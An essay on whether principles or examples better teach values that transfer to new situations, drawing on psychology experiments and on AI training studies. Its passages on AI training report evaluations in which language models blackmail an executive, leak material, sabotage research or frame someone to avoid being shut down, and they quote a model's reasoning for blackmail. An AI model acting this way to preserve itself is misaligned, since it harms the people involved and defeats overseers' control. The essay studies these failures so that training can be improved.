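# Do principles or examples transfer better when teaching values?

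## What counts as a principle, an example and transfer

A parent, school, employer or AI developer can teach a value through principles or examples. A *principle* is a general statement of what to do or what to value, with or without the reasons for it. An *example* is a particular case from which the learner is meant to draw a general lesson. *Transfer* means using what one has learned in a situation different from the one in which one learned it. Transfer is the main purpose of teaching values, since no teacher can rehearse every situation in which a pupil will need to be honest. Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century, mostly with school subjects and puzzles. AI developers now face a similar problem with language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Developers want these models to behave well in tasks that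 nobody foresaw.

### One value, four lessons

Suppose a garage owner wants his apprentice to be honest with customers. He can give her a bare rule, such as "never mislead customers about their cars". He can add the reason, which is that customers cannot inspect their own brakes and have to rely on what the garage tells them. He can let her listen while he phones a customer to admit that the garage cracked his mirror and will pay for it. This is a *demonstration*, an example in which someone carries out the desired conduct. Or he can wait until she drafts a message saying "brakes all done" when one part has not arrived, point out what the customer would wrongly believe, and rewrite the message with her. This is a *critique*, a judgement of a response against a principle, usually followed by a corrected response. Schools also use the *worked example*, which sets out a problem and its full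 solution step by step, whereas a demonstration may show only the finished conduct.

Most real lessons combine these forms. The owner will probably explain himself once he puts the phone down, which adds a principle to his demonstration. The critique is based on a principle and ends with a demonstration.

AI training data mixes principles and examples just as much. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of conversations built by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude first answered after being instructed to follow the company's written principles. It then reviewed the whole conversation against the relevant passage of those principles and rewrote the answer. A model trained on these conversations sees only demonstrations, but they were revised against a principle and are full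 of reasons. The same team's training documents, which might seem to belong on the "principles" side of the comparison, include about 12,000 fictional stories, many of them about an AI getting through an ordinary difficult conversation.

So the question "principles or examples?" is hard to test in that form, but researchers can compare how much of each a learner gets, which comes first, and what the principles or examples contain.

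The content of a principle matters, because two versions of the same principle can give different reasons, or none. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, wrote the same five rules for a model in three ways. In the barest version, the rule on harm begins "ChatGPT does not help anyone cause serious harm" and gives no reason. Another version adds that the rules bind ChatGPT because its governing document assigns them. The third derives the rule from American interests, on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. Both longer versions count as a rule with a reason, but "because the document assigns it" is an appeal to authority, which gives a learner little help with cases the wording doesn't cover.

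Three terms from research on learning are relevant to the order and proportion of principles and examples. A *schema* is a mental structure that keeps what several cases share and drops their surface details. *Analogical encoding* means learning a schema by comparing two cases while both are still new, so the examples come first and the learner draws the general idea from them. *Expertise reversal* is the finding that guidance which helps novices can hinder learners who already know the subject, which suggests that no single mix of principles and examples will suit everyone.

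### Near and far transfer

Transfer is *near* when the new situation closely resembles the one in which the person learned, and *far* when it differs substantially. If the apprentice writes to another customer a week after the message about the brakes and admits that an exhaust part is late, that is near transfer. If three years later, as treasurer of a sports club, she tells a members' meeting that she miscounted the subscriptions, that is far transfer, provided the lesson at the garage contributed to her admission.

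Most cases lie in between. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, split the distance into nine dimensions. Three concern what transfers: the skill learned, the change in performance the researcher looks for, and the demands on memory. The other six concern the change of context, and the apprentice's two cases differ on all six.

| Dimension of context | Near: the late exhaust part | Far: the club's subscriptions |
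|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | car repair again | bookkeeping |
| Physical context | the same garage | a meeting hall |
| Temporal context | a week later | three years later |
| Functional context | paid work | a hobby |
| Social context | one customer | a roomful of members |
| Modality | a written message | a spoken statement |

A single case of transfer can be near on some dimensions and far on others. *Transfer* (Kaminske and colleagues, 2020), a review of the psychology for biology teachers, gives the example of a student who learns genetics in class and then talks with a relative over the winter break about the odds that a baby will have brown eyes. The knowledge is almost the same and the course is recent, but the setting has changed from a classroom to a family gathering, and the task has changed from answering exam questions to holding a conversation.

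Topics alone are a poor guide to how far a learner has to transfer knowledge. The same review compares two experiments on whether quizzes help students to transfer what they have read. In one, students applied what they knew about bat wings to a new aircraft design. In the other, students failed to transfer one idea in a textbook section on evolution to another idea in the same section. Bats and aircraft sound further apart than two ideas from one section, but the review classes them as nearer in the knowledge domain and explains the different results that way. Another possible explanation is that the second experiment didn't test transfer at all, since a fact about fossils and the "molecular clock" need not contain the answer to a question about genetic differences between species.

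Test designers therefore separate surface from structure. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* tested *near* transfer by giving learners four new patients whose stories differed from those in the worked examples but who needed the same treatment.

Barnett and Ceci thought that the long dispute over whether far transfer happens came from comparing "apples and oranges", and that it is a mistake to give far transfer a single effect size. This applies to values too, so the claim that principles transfer better than examples is incomplete until someone specifies how far and in which respects.

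### Stating a value, recognising it and acting on it

To transfer a concept, a student must recognise that earlier knowledge is relevant, recall it accurately and then apply it. In an example from Kaminske and colleagues, students learn about energy in chemistry and then fail to recognise it in biology, sometimes only because the teacher uses a different word for it. Psychologists use the term *inert knowledge* for knowledge that people have but cannot apply in new situations (*Promotion of knowledge transfer and retention in year 2 medical students*).

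Applying the concept of energy takes a student some effort, but acting on a value can also require a sacrifice. If the apprentice tells a customer about a botched repair, she may cost the garage money and damage her own standing. None of Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions covers this difference. A study of value teaching can therefore measure any of three outcomes: whether learners can state the value, whether they recognise a situation to which it applies, and whether they act on it when doing so requires a sacrifice. The apprentice may recite the rule but not notice that "brakes all done" breaks it, or she may notice and send the message anyway.

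Studies that measure more than one outcome often find that the outcomes do not change together. Little and Bjork (2026), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, report on an intervention that taught students effective ways to study. The students largely remembered the methods but did not use them more over time, and Little and Bjork point to the time and planning the methods require. In a study of teaching honesty, Stephens, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Can Online Academic Integrity Instruction Affect University Students' Perceptions*, asked students separately about their understanding of the rules and their own cheating, and changes in one did not match changes in the other.

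Language models can also recognise a problem with an action and still take it. In one test, a model could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. In a typical piece of reasoning quoted by Kutasov and colleagues, a model that chose blackmail wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", then argued that shutdown would end its ability to serve its goal. The team therefore measured the outcomes separately, using factual questions about the company's written principles, open-ended questions about values, and simulated situations in which the model could do harm. Models also answered questions about values differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or "what do you think".

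### How a language model learns values

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining* the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters, written θ, so as to make this sum small:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the model assigned to it based on the preceding tokens. The lower this probability, the larger the penalty. Pretraining leaves a model able to continue almost any text, including science fiction about treacherous machines. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on expectations from such text wherever its later training has gaps.

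*Document training* continues the same kind of prediction on synthetic articles, reports or stories about the model's values, before any training on conversations. Researchers call it midtraining or synthetic document fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), an experiment that gave a small Llama model extra documents about compassion, treats midtraining and synthetic document fine-tuning as mechanically equivalent.

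In *demonstration training*, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce replies like those in conversations where the assistant behaves as the developer wants. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

A *constitution* is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave and why. OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec, and says in *our approach to the model spec* that it covers both background values and explicit rules. Principles in such documents can conflict. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 user requests that force a trade-off between principles, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities.

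Khursheed and colleagues used a constitution at every stage after pretraining. They first had a model write documents describing the constitution's rules in various settings, and trained on those. For the demonstrations, they put the constitution in the instructions of a model answering sample questions and kept only the answers that agreed with it. They then deleted the instructions and trained on the remaining questions and answers, so the model had to learn the behavior without seeing the constitution. During reinforcement learning, another model judged each answer against the constitution. A model can therefore be taught the same principles through documents that describe them, through examples generated using them, or only through the scores its answers receive.

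Researchers test transfer with an *out-of-distribution test*, the AI counterpart of a far-transfer test, which puts the model into situations unlike those in its training data. Many of the experiments on Claude use the *agentic misalignment evaluation*, which Anthropic published in 2025. The model plays an AI agent inside a fictional company, with a goal set by its instructions and tools such as email. It discovers that the company is about to replace it or wipe it, and finds a harmful way to prevent this. In the best-known scenario, the executive behind the decision is having an affair, and the model can threaten to expose him or let the shutdown go ahead. In another, it can leak confidential material. Kutasov and colleagues report how often the model chooses the harmful action, averaged over blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The evaluation tests whether the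 model behaves well even when that means giving up the goal it was pursuing.

Whether this test measures near or far transfer depends on the model's training. It measures near transfer for the models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on thousands of invented scenarios much like the test. They trained another model on the advice conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so for that model the same test measures far transfer. The test is also less informative for some newer models. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, cite blackmail rates of up to 96% from the original work, but the four newer models they tested refused the published blackmail and espionage scenarios under both ordinary prompting and the paper's method, so the method could not show an improvement. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5,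 whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios. A later model could score perfectly either because it learned the value or because it had read about the test.

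## What words convey and what demonstrations convey

When the apprentice hears the garage owner admit that the garage cracked a customer's mirror, she has one example of honest conduct, and several values would explain it. He may believe in owning up to damage, or in telling customers everything, or he may only want to avoid a complaint. Psychologists often model learning from examples as inference among such candidates. The learner weighs each candidate by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the examples, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

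P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) / Σₕ′ P(X | h′) P(h′)

Here h is a candidate rule and X is the set of examples. The *prior*, P(h), is the rule's plausibility before any examples. The *likelihood*, P(X | h), is the probability of seeing those examples if the rule is right. The denominator sums over all the candidates so that the results add up to 1.

The likelihood depends on how much a rule covers. Suppose the learner assumes that each example is a random draw from the cases under the rule. A rule that covers |h| cases then gives each of them a probability of 1/|h|, and for n examples

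P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

or zero if any example falls outside the rule. So among the rules that fit, a narrow one gains on a broad one with every further example. This is the *size principle*. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 8 and 64 will suspect "powers of two" rather than "even numbers", because three even numbers picked at random would hardly ever all be powers of two.

### Four phone calls

Suppose the apprentice considers only two values the owner might hold. The narrow one is "own up to damage we cause", and the broad one is "tell customers whatever they would want to know about their cars". Say there are 40 kinds of occasion on which the owner could volunteer something. The broad value covers all 40, and the narrow value covers 10 of them. The apprentice thinks well of the owner, so she starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that he holds the broad value and a 20% chance that he holds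 the narrow one.

Then she hears the call about the mirror, which fits both values. The narrow value scores 0.2 × 1/10 = 0.02 and the broad value scores 0.8 × 1/40 = 0.02, so the two are now equally likely. Each further call about damage multiplies the odds in favor of the narrow value by four.

| Calls about damage | Narrow value | Broad value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
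| 3 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

The last column also gives the probability she assigns to the owner wanting her to tell a customer that his old tyres will last another year. After hearing four honest calls, she is less likely to extend the lesson to tyres than she was before. A single call about tyres would reverse this, because the narrow value doesn't cover such a call and the probability of that value would fall to zero.

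The result depends on where she thinks the examples come from. If she thinks she heard four calls about damage only because the garage had more accidents than usual that month, both values fit the calls equally well and she stays at 80%.

People do seem to reason roughly in this way about rules of conduct. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island with two invented groups, about a third of each wearing an item such as a ribbon. A video then identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule, and participants had to judge whether the rule applied to everyone or only to that group. They applied it to the other group 28% of the time when the four came from a minority of 20%, and 48% of the time when the four came from a majority of 80%. The size principle predicts a difference in this direction. But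 a learner who began with no preference between the two possible rules would have applied the rule to the other group only 0.1% and 29% of the time, so the adults read the rule much more broadly than the examples alone warranted. Children of seven and eight answered much as the adults did, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone whatever the proportions.

Without a preference for broad rules, examples would not transfer at all, because if every possible rule started out equally plausible, learners would always favor the one that covers exactly the cases seen so far. This preference may come from experience. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, participants who had first learned three rules about consequences expected a new rule to be about consequences too, although people normally expect a rule to forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it.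 Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, trace fine moral distinctions of this kind to the size principle.

Some language models have lacked this preference. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini a game in which the player sees a few numbers from a hidden concept and judges which other numbers up to 100 belong to it. Given a single number such as 15, people accepted some of its neighbours and some multiples of 5, while the model rarely accepted any other number. With four examples, the model's answers came about as close to the Bayesian prediction as people's did. Its answers were best described by a version of the calculation without priors, which always ranks the narrowest rule that fits highest. This is weak evidence about how a current model would generalise a value from training,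 because OpenAI has since released much stronger models and the examples were in the prompt, not the training data.

A learner also has to be able to think of the right rule. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that updating cannot by itself explain how anyone acquires a concept, because it only shifts weight between hypotheses the learner can already represent. If it has never occurred to the apprentice that customers can't inspect their own brakes, she cannot learn a value that depends on that fact, however many calls she listens to.

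### Telling a rule and showing it

The owner could have said "tell customers whatever they would want to know" instead of leaving her to infer the value from the calls. That sentence would have ruled out the narrow value, which four calls had made nearly certain. But as Partington and colleagues note, people outside the law rarely spell out the full scope of a rule, and parents correcting a small child mostly say "no!" or "don't!".

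In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested what a teacher gains by using words. They paired strangers in an online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen and collect objects, each worth plus or minus one point. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds. The learner could see what the objects looked like, but only the teacher could see what they were worth. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either typed messages to the learner or replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to say what each kind of object was worth.

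The points depended on a concept at one of three levels of complexity. At the lowest level, only one feature mattered. For example, triangles might be good and squares bad. The intermediate level combined two features, and one teacher described such a concept as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The highest level combined all three features. The complexity scores for the levels are 1, 4 and 6, the number of terms in the shortest logical formula for the concept.

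In the 208 pairs that finished, learners did better with chat than with demonstrations, and the gap widened as the concepts became more complex. Based on the regression coefficients, the odds of a correct answer with chat were about 1.2 times the odds with demonstrations for the simplest concepts and about 3.6 times for the most complex.

Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. Someone who saw the teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles were good and everything else was bad. This effect was weak (p = 0.045), and some teachers may have simplified the hard concepts on purpose. Still, the inference model predicts it if people find simple rules more plausible to begin with. A garage, for example, might have a rule to tell customers everything about their own cars but nothing about anyone else's. An apprentice who only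 listened to calls could easily learn to be open with customers but miss the exception for other people's cars.

The advantage might have come from the words themselves or from the general rules that teachers expressed in them. To separate the two, Sumers and colleagues ran a second experiment with 284 pairs and the two easier levels. Some teachers saw only where the objects lay and which were worth points, not their colour, shape or filling. They could type as freely as before, but they had to refer to objects by position, as in "top left the top 2 are negative". These teachers sent more text than the other chat teachers, but their learners understood the concept much less well than the other chat learners did. Even at the easiest level, their learners scored fewer points over the ten rounds than learners who watched demonstrations.

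Hiding the features hardly affected the demonstrations. Most demonstrators played as well as they could, which didn't require knowing what the learner saw. Of their 1,430 replays, 1,078 reached the highest possible score for the round.

A message about the top left corner is an example put into words. So the chat teachers in the first experiment did well because they could state a rule, and typing gave the teachers in the second experiment no advantage because they could only describe particular cases. The players' ratings fit this. At the intermediate level, demonstrators found the game easy but their learners found it hard, because the learners had to do all the inferring. Chat teachers and their learners agreed that the game was easy when the teacher could see the features and hard when the teacher could not.

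An earlier version of the game produced an even sharper contrast. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had 164 pairs play for objects worth between −10 and 10 points, and again hid the colours and shapes from some of the teachers. The learners' average final scores were:

| Teaching by | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only the points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
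| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat did not help when the teacher could not see what the learner saw.

Demonstration was less precise, though. Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing, while colour set the size of the gain or loss. Learners who watched demonstrations learned that circles were good, but only those whose chat teachers could see the colours valued the best combination, such as pink circles, as highly as they should have. The chat teachers' failing was that they named the best object straight away and mentioned the worthless triangles late or never. The 2020 paper suggests demonstrating first and correcting in words afterwards, but neither study tested this.

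Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, found a similar pattern in pairs of small neural networks, one teacher and one student, trained on a game with coloured shapes of different value. The teacher could send either ten symbols with no prior meaning or two demonstrations. Students learned more from demonstrations when the game had three colours and three shapes, but more from symbols when it had four or more of each. When the teacher had trained on only 5% of the possible games, students given demonstrations did no better than chance, while students given symbols stayed well above it. In one such run the teacher used only two different messages, so each must have covered many games, perhaps with a meaning close to "red and blue are good". The networks had no common language at the start, but after 128,000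 games of joint training they shared their symbols more completely than most people share a vocabulary.

### Doing a task and showing it

The demonstrators in these games may not have been very good teachers. Their replays in the 2020 game didn't count towards the score, so they could have collected a single object to show what it was worth, but Sumers and colleagues found no sign of such strategies. Other experiments suggest that people can demonstrate more cleverly.

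Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), start from the observation that {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are both sets of even numbers, but only the second would teach anyone what "even" means. They model a good teacher as someone who picks the example d that makes a learner most likely to infer the intended rule h:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher prefers informative examples. Suppose the garage owner holds the broad value and can let the apprentice hear one call. A call about damage would leave her 50% confident that he holds the broad value, and a call about tyres would make her 100% confident. With α = 1, he picks the call about tyres two times in three, and he picks it more often as α increases.

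In one experiment, 60 people crossed a grid in which some colours of tile were safe and others lost the player points. One group played only for points. The other group also knew that a partner would watch them and then have to cross a different grid. This second group took detours over several kinds of safe tile and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 times in the first group, but won about as many points. A standard algorithm that infers people's goals from their behaviour recovered the true values of the tiles better from the teaching group's paths, although it did not allow for the possibility that the player was teaching. By the same logic, records of people doing their jobs well may be poorer teaching material, for a person or a machine, than examples chosen for teaching.

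Human observers can learn still more from a deliberate demonstration if they recognise that it is deliberate. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that a pause or a repetition carries special meaning only when the actor and the observer both understand that the actor means to convey something. So demonstrations also depend on common ground, though the 2020 and 2023 games suggest they depend on it much less than words do.

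### Whether people share the word "fair"

Learning a rule about coloured shapes is very different from learning values. The learners in these games earned more by following the rule, so following it never required a sacrifice. Their final test covered the same eight kinds of object they had collected for ten rounds, so it tested near transfer at most. Everyone who took part also knew what "pink" and "triangle" meant. The games show that a statement teaches a rule well if teacher and learner both have the concepts in it, but it is much less certain that they share the concepts behind moral words.

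The meanings of even ordinary words vary more from person to person than people think. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected judgements of similarity and of features for a range of words, and estimated that common nouns have at least ten to thirty different versions of their meaning. People mostly assumed, wrongly, that others shared their version. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers who study abstract concepts, warns that the usual practice of averaging people's answers hides such differences.

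People probably disagree more about what "fair" means than about what most nouns mean. *On Fairness* (2011), by the British think tank Policy Exchange, defines fairness as a kind of proportion related to equality and desert, and lists promises, family obligations and private property as cases where being fair is undesirable. On that definition, parents who buy Christmas presents only for their own children are not being fair, and are right not to be. Many people would agree that the parents are right but say there is nothing unfair about it, because they use the word differently.

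That kind of agreement may be enough for most purposes. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without having the same concepts, and two people who define "fair" differently will still give the same answer in most everyday cases. But a teacher who states a principle wants it to work in cases that nobody has discussed, and those are the cases where a difference in meaning is most likely to show.

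It is also harder to notice than anything in the experiments. The chat teachers who could not see colours knew this and wrote about positions instead. But when a manager tells a new supervisor to share out the weekend shifts fairly, he may mean that everyone should work the same number, while she thinks he means that parents of small children should work fewer. Both will think he has taught her the rule until the first rota goes up. He could have found out earlier by describing two or three members of staff and asking her how many weekends each should work.

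## When teaching the rule alone transfers to new cases

Even when teacher and learner mean the same thing by a rule, the learner has to apply it in situations the lesson did not cover. Psychologists have mostly studied this with rules from physics, statistics and mathematics, where answers are easier to mark than in ethics.

### The underwater target

In the best-known early experiment, which Charles Judd published in 1908, children threw darts at a target under water. All of them practised, and half also learned how light bends when it enters water. Both groups did equally well on the practice task, but the children who had learned about refraction did much better when the depth of the water changed. This account comes from *Refraction of light in water* (Glessmer, 2016), which draws on Barnett and Ceci's summary.

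A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a child looks down at the water at 45 degrees. Because light bends at the surface, the target is closer to her than it appears, and a dart that flew straight along her line of sight would overshoot by about 37% of the depth. That is 11 centimetres in water 30 centimetres deep, and 4 centimetres in water 10 centimetres deep. A child who has practised only in the deeper water has learned to aim 11 centimetres short, so if she does the same in the shallow water, her dart will land about 7 centimetres short of the target. The explanation of refraction gives her a way to tell that the correction depends on depth, which she could not learn from practising at a single depth.

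The size of Judd's effect is hard to judge because the experiment has been passed down without scores. Hendrickson and Schroeder repeated it in 1941, with better documentation, using boys who fired air guns at a submerged target. Boys who had read an explanation of refraction needed slightly fewer shots to adjust to a new depth. Unlike Judd's pupils, they also had an advantage at the first depth. Every child in both experiments also practised, so the experiments compared practice with and without a principle. The new task was also similar to the first, since only the depth of the water changed.

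### The law of large numbers

*The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) came closer to testing a rule without examples. The rule was the law of large numbers: a larger random sample is likely to match its population more closely. It applies when someone judges a restaurant on one meal or a colleague on one meeting.

The 347 participants were adults and high school students from suburban New Jersey. Some of them had a *rule* lesson. They read four pages about sampling, then watched an experimenter draw gumballs from a glass urn in which 70% were blue and 30% red. He drew samples of 1, 4 and 25. The typical gap between the share of blue in a sample of n and the share in the urn is

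√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

or 46, 23 and 9 percentage points for the three sizes. Others had an *examples* lesson, made up of three everyday problems, each followed by an answer that analysed it using the law. Another group had both lessons. There were also two comparison groups, one with no training and one that read only a one-sentence definition of the law and a brief example about opinion polls.

Everyone then wrote answers to 15 problems that the law applied to. Fong and colleagues counted how many answers used any statistical idea and how many of those used it well.

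| Training | Answers using statistics | Share of those that were good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Rule | 56% | 67% |
| Examples | 54% | 66% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% |

The rule lesson, which explained the rule with reasons and a demonstration, worked about as well as the examples lesson, and the benefits of the two roughly added up. The one-sentence definition had no detectable effect.

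However, both lessons mixed the rule with examples. The rule lesson included the urn, which is a sort of example, and the examples lesson named the law and showed how it applied to each case. The experiment therefore compared a thorough explanation using one artificial case to three everyday cases with short explanations. It cannot show what people would have learned from everyday cases alone.

The lessons transferred to kinds of problem they had not covered. The test problems involved obvious chance, such as slot machines; things one can measure, such as sports results; or personal judgements, such as which college a student would like better. People used statistics in 75%, 48% and 33% of their answers to these three kinds, respectively. All the examples in the lessons came from the measurable kind, yet training raised the use of statistics by about the same amount for all three. A second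 experiment, with 166 students, compared an untrained group with three groups that had the rule lesson followed by examples of only one kind. The trained students gained no more on the kind they had studied than on the others. Examples about obvious chance helped somewhat less overall. Students who saw them used statistics in 72% of their answers, compared with 81% and 79% for students who saw examples of the other two kinds and 53% for untrained students.

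Most of the difficulty lay in noticing that the law applied. When people gave a statistical answer, its quality hardly depended on the kind of problem. Fong and colleagues also asked why a traveller who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed on returning. Only 5% of college students without statistical training mentioned chance. In a version where the traveller chose dishes by dropping a pencil on an unreadable menu, 50% did. The students had some idea of chance in both cases, but more of them thought of it when the dishes were chosen at random.

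Examples did teach one thing that the rule lesson left out. In one problem, a tax auditor checks 4,000 randomly chosen returns and finds as many errors in the government's favour as in the taxpayers'. Her boss insists that a larger sample would prove her wrong. People taught only the rule were more likely to agree with him that the sample was too small. They had learned that bigger samples are better, but not how to tell when a sample is big enough. One of the three worked problems in the examples lesson had a similar structure, and people who had seen it made this mistake less often.

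### Two weeks later

The conditions of the main experiment favoured transfer. Participants took the test straight after the lesson, and the trained participants were told that the law might help with many of the problems. People often fail to think of a relevant lesson without such a hint.

Fong and colleagues removed the hint in another experiment. They telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, for what they presented as a survey of opinions on sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good statistical explanation is that he won the award partly because he had an unusually good year. Of the students called at the start of term, 16% gave a statistical explanation, compared with 37% of those called at the end. On a question about batting averages, the share rose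 from 50% to 70%, but two other questions showed no effect, and the researchers could not explain why. This is much farther transfer than in the laboratory, but a term's course includes many examples and exercises, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rule alone.

In a 1991 study, Fong and Nisbett taught students the law of large numbers using examples from either sport or ability testing, then tested them in both fields, some immediately and some two weeks later. On the immediate test, the field the examples came from made no difference. After two weeks, students did better in the field they had trained in, but in the other field they still did better than people without training. The general rule seems to have faded faster than the ability to use it on familiar material.

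Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, accepted that the improvement was statistically significant but objected that most college students still did not apply the training to the problems. Both sides can be right, because a lesson can noticeably raise the average even if most learners don't form a dependable habit. Parents and employers usually want that habit when they teach a value such as honesty.

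### Why lessons in logic do less

Logic has been harder to teach this way. The standard test is Peter Wason's selection task. People see four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, and are told that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 4 would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, often by choosing the 4.

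Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues (1986) taught students the logic of "if" in the abstract and then gave them selection problems. Neither the abstract lesson alone nor a term's course in logic helped much. The lesson helped only when students also saw how to apply it to such problems.

Nisbett and his co-workers favoured the explanation that a rule transfers when it refines one the learner already uses. People have a rough version of the law of large numbers before anyone teaches it to them. Even on the problems about personal judgement, slightly more than 20% of untrained answers were statistical. The lesson on sampling made this existing idea sharper and easier to call on. On this view, the abstract lesson on the logician's "if" didn't work because people don't ordinarily reason with that rule. In *Teaching reasoning* (1987), Nisbett, Fong and colleagues concluded optimistically that even brief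 formal training in rules people already use in rough form can improve everyday reasoning.

People do reason with general rules when a problem concerns what someone may or must do. Fong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to check that every sealed letter carried a 50-lire stamp, and they easily chose the right envelopes. Cheng and Holyoak explained such results by *pragmatic reasoning schemas*, which Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes as general rules that people learn from experience. These schemas are broader than a memory of particular letters and stamps but narrower than formal logic, and they include one for permission and one for obligation. Cheng and colleagues found that a short lesson about obligations improved students' answers, while a lesson in pure logic did not.

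The same puzzle could use the garage's rule, "if we damage a car, we tell its owner". The fronts of four job sheets read "damaged", "undamaged", "owner told" and "owner not told", and the other half of the information is on the back. Most people would probably see that they should check "damaged" and "owner not told", which are logically equivalent to the A and the 7.

Graduate education offers some further support. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett's *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* compared students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved statistical and methodological reasoning. Students of psychology, medicine and law also improved at problems involving "if" statements, although their courses taught no formal logic. Chemistry students did not improve at either kind of reasoning. The likely reason is that the other subjects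 give constant practice with uncertain causes or contractual duties. Because students choose their own subjects, this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

This explanation risks being circular, because one can always say that the learner already had the rule if a lesson works and lacked it if the lesson fails. To avoid this, researchers have to measure what people do before the lesson. Fong and colleagues did so, and they accepted that short lessons might work only on problems that some untrained people already answer well. If the explanation is right, teaching values by rule is fairly promising, since nearly everyone already has some idea of honesty and some practice in reasoning about duties. It also implies that a rule will do little to teach a value the learner has never used in any form.

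### Abstract symbols against measuring cups

Teachers usually illustrate the rules they state, and mathematicians and teachers have argued for years over whether those illustrations should resemble everyday life. In 2008 a team led by Jennifer Kaminski published an experiment in *Science* that seemed to settle the matter against everyday illustrations. According to Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008), college students who had learned from concrete examples "couldn't apply that knowledge to new situations".

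The students learned a structure that mathematicians call a group of order 3. It works like adding 0, 1 and 2 on a clock face with three hours:

1 + 1 = 2,  1 + 2 = 0,  2 + 2 = 1

and adding 0 changes nothing. Some students learned it with measuring cups. Two cups that are each two-thirds full will fill one cup and leave a third of a cup over, which corresponds to 2 + 2 = 1. Others learned it with arbitrary shapes such as a flag and a circle, which combined according to rules that an archaeologist was supposedly trying to decipher. Everyone then had to work out a children's game from another country, played with pictures of objects such as a ladybird and a vase. The experimenters told them that it followed the rules they had just learned, and showed them a few examples.

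Both groups learned their own material about equally well, scoring 80% with the shapes and 76% with the cups. On the children's game, students who had learned with shapes scored 76% and those who had learned with cups scored 44%. Kaminski's team also tried using three concrete versions instead of one, and a concrete version followed by an abstract one. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that students who had seen only the abstract version did better than those who had seen both.

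Both groups received explicit rules, examples and practice questions. They differed in whether the examples resembled anything familiar, so this result does not show that principles transfer better than examples.

De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, objected to the test. Ladybirds and vases are pictures of real things, but in the game they are arbitrary tokens, just like the flag and the circle. The students who had learned with shapes therefore had an easier jump to make. De Bock and colleagues repeated the experiment with 105 Belgian students and added a second test that used slices of pizza. Trninic, Kapur and Sinha, in *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"*, tabulate the average scores:

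| Learned with | Test with arbitrary objects | Test with pizza slices |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary shapes | 75% | 73% |
| Measuring cups | 50% | 84% |

The results supported both the original finding and the objection to it. Students who learned with cups did better on the pizza test than students who learned with shapes, but worse on the vase test. An advantage of the shapes is that students who learned with them did about equally well on both tests. Someone who cannot predict where a pupil will need the rule might prefer that to a high score on one test and a low score on the other.

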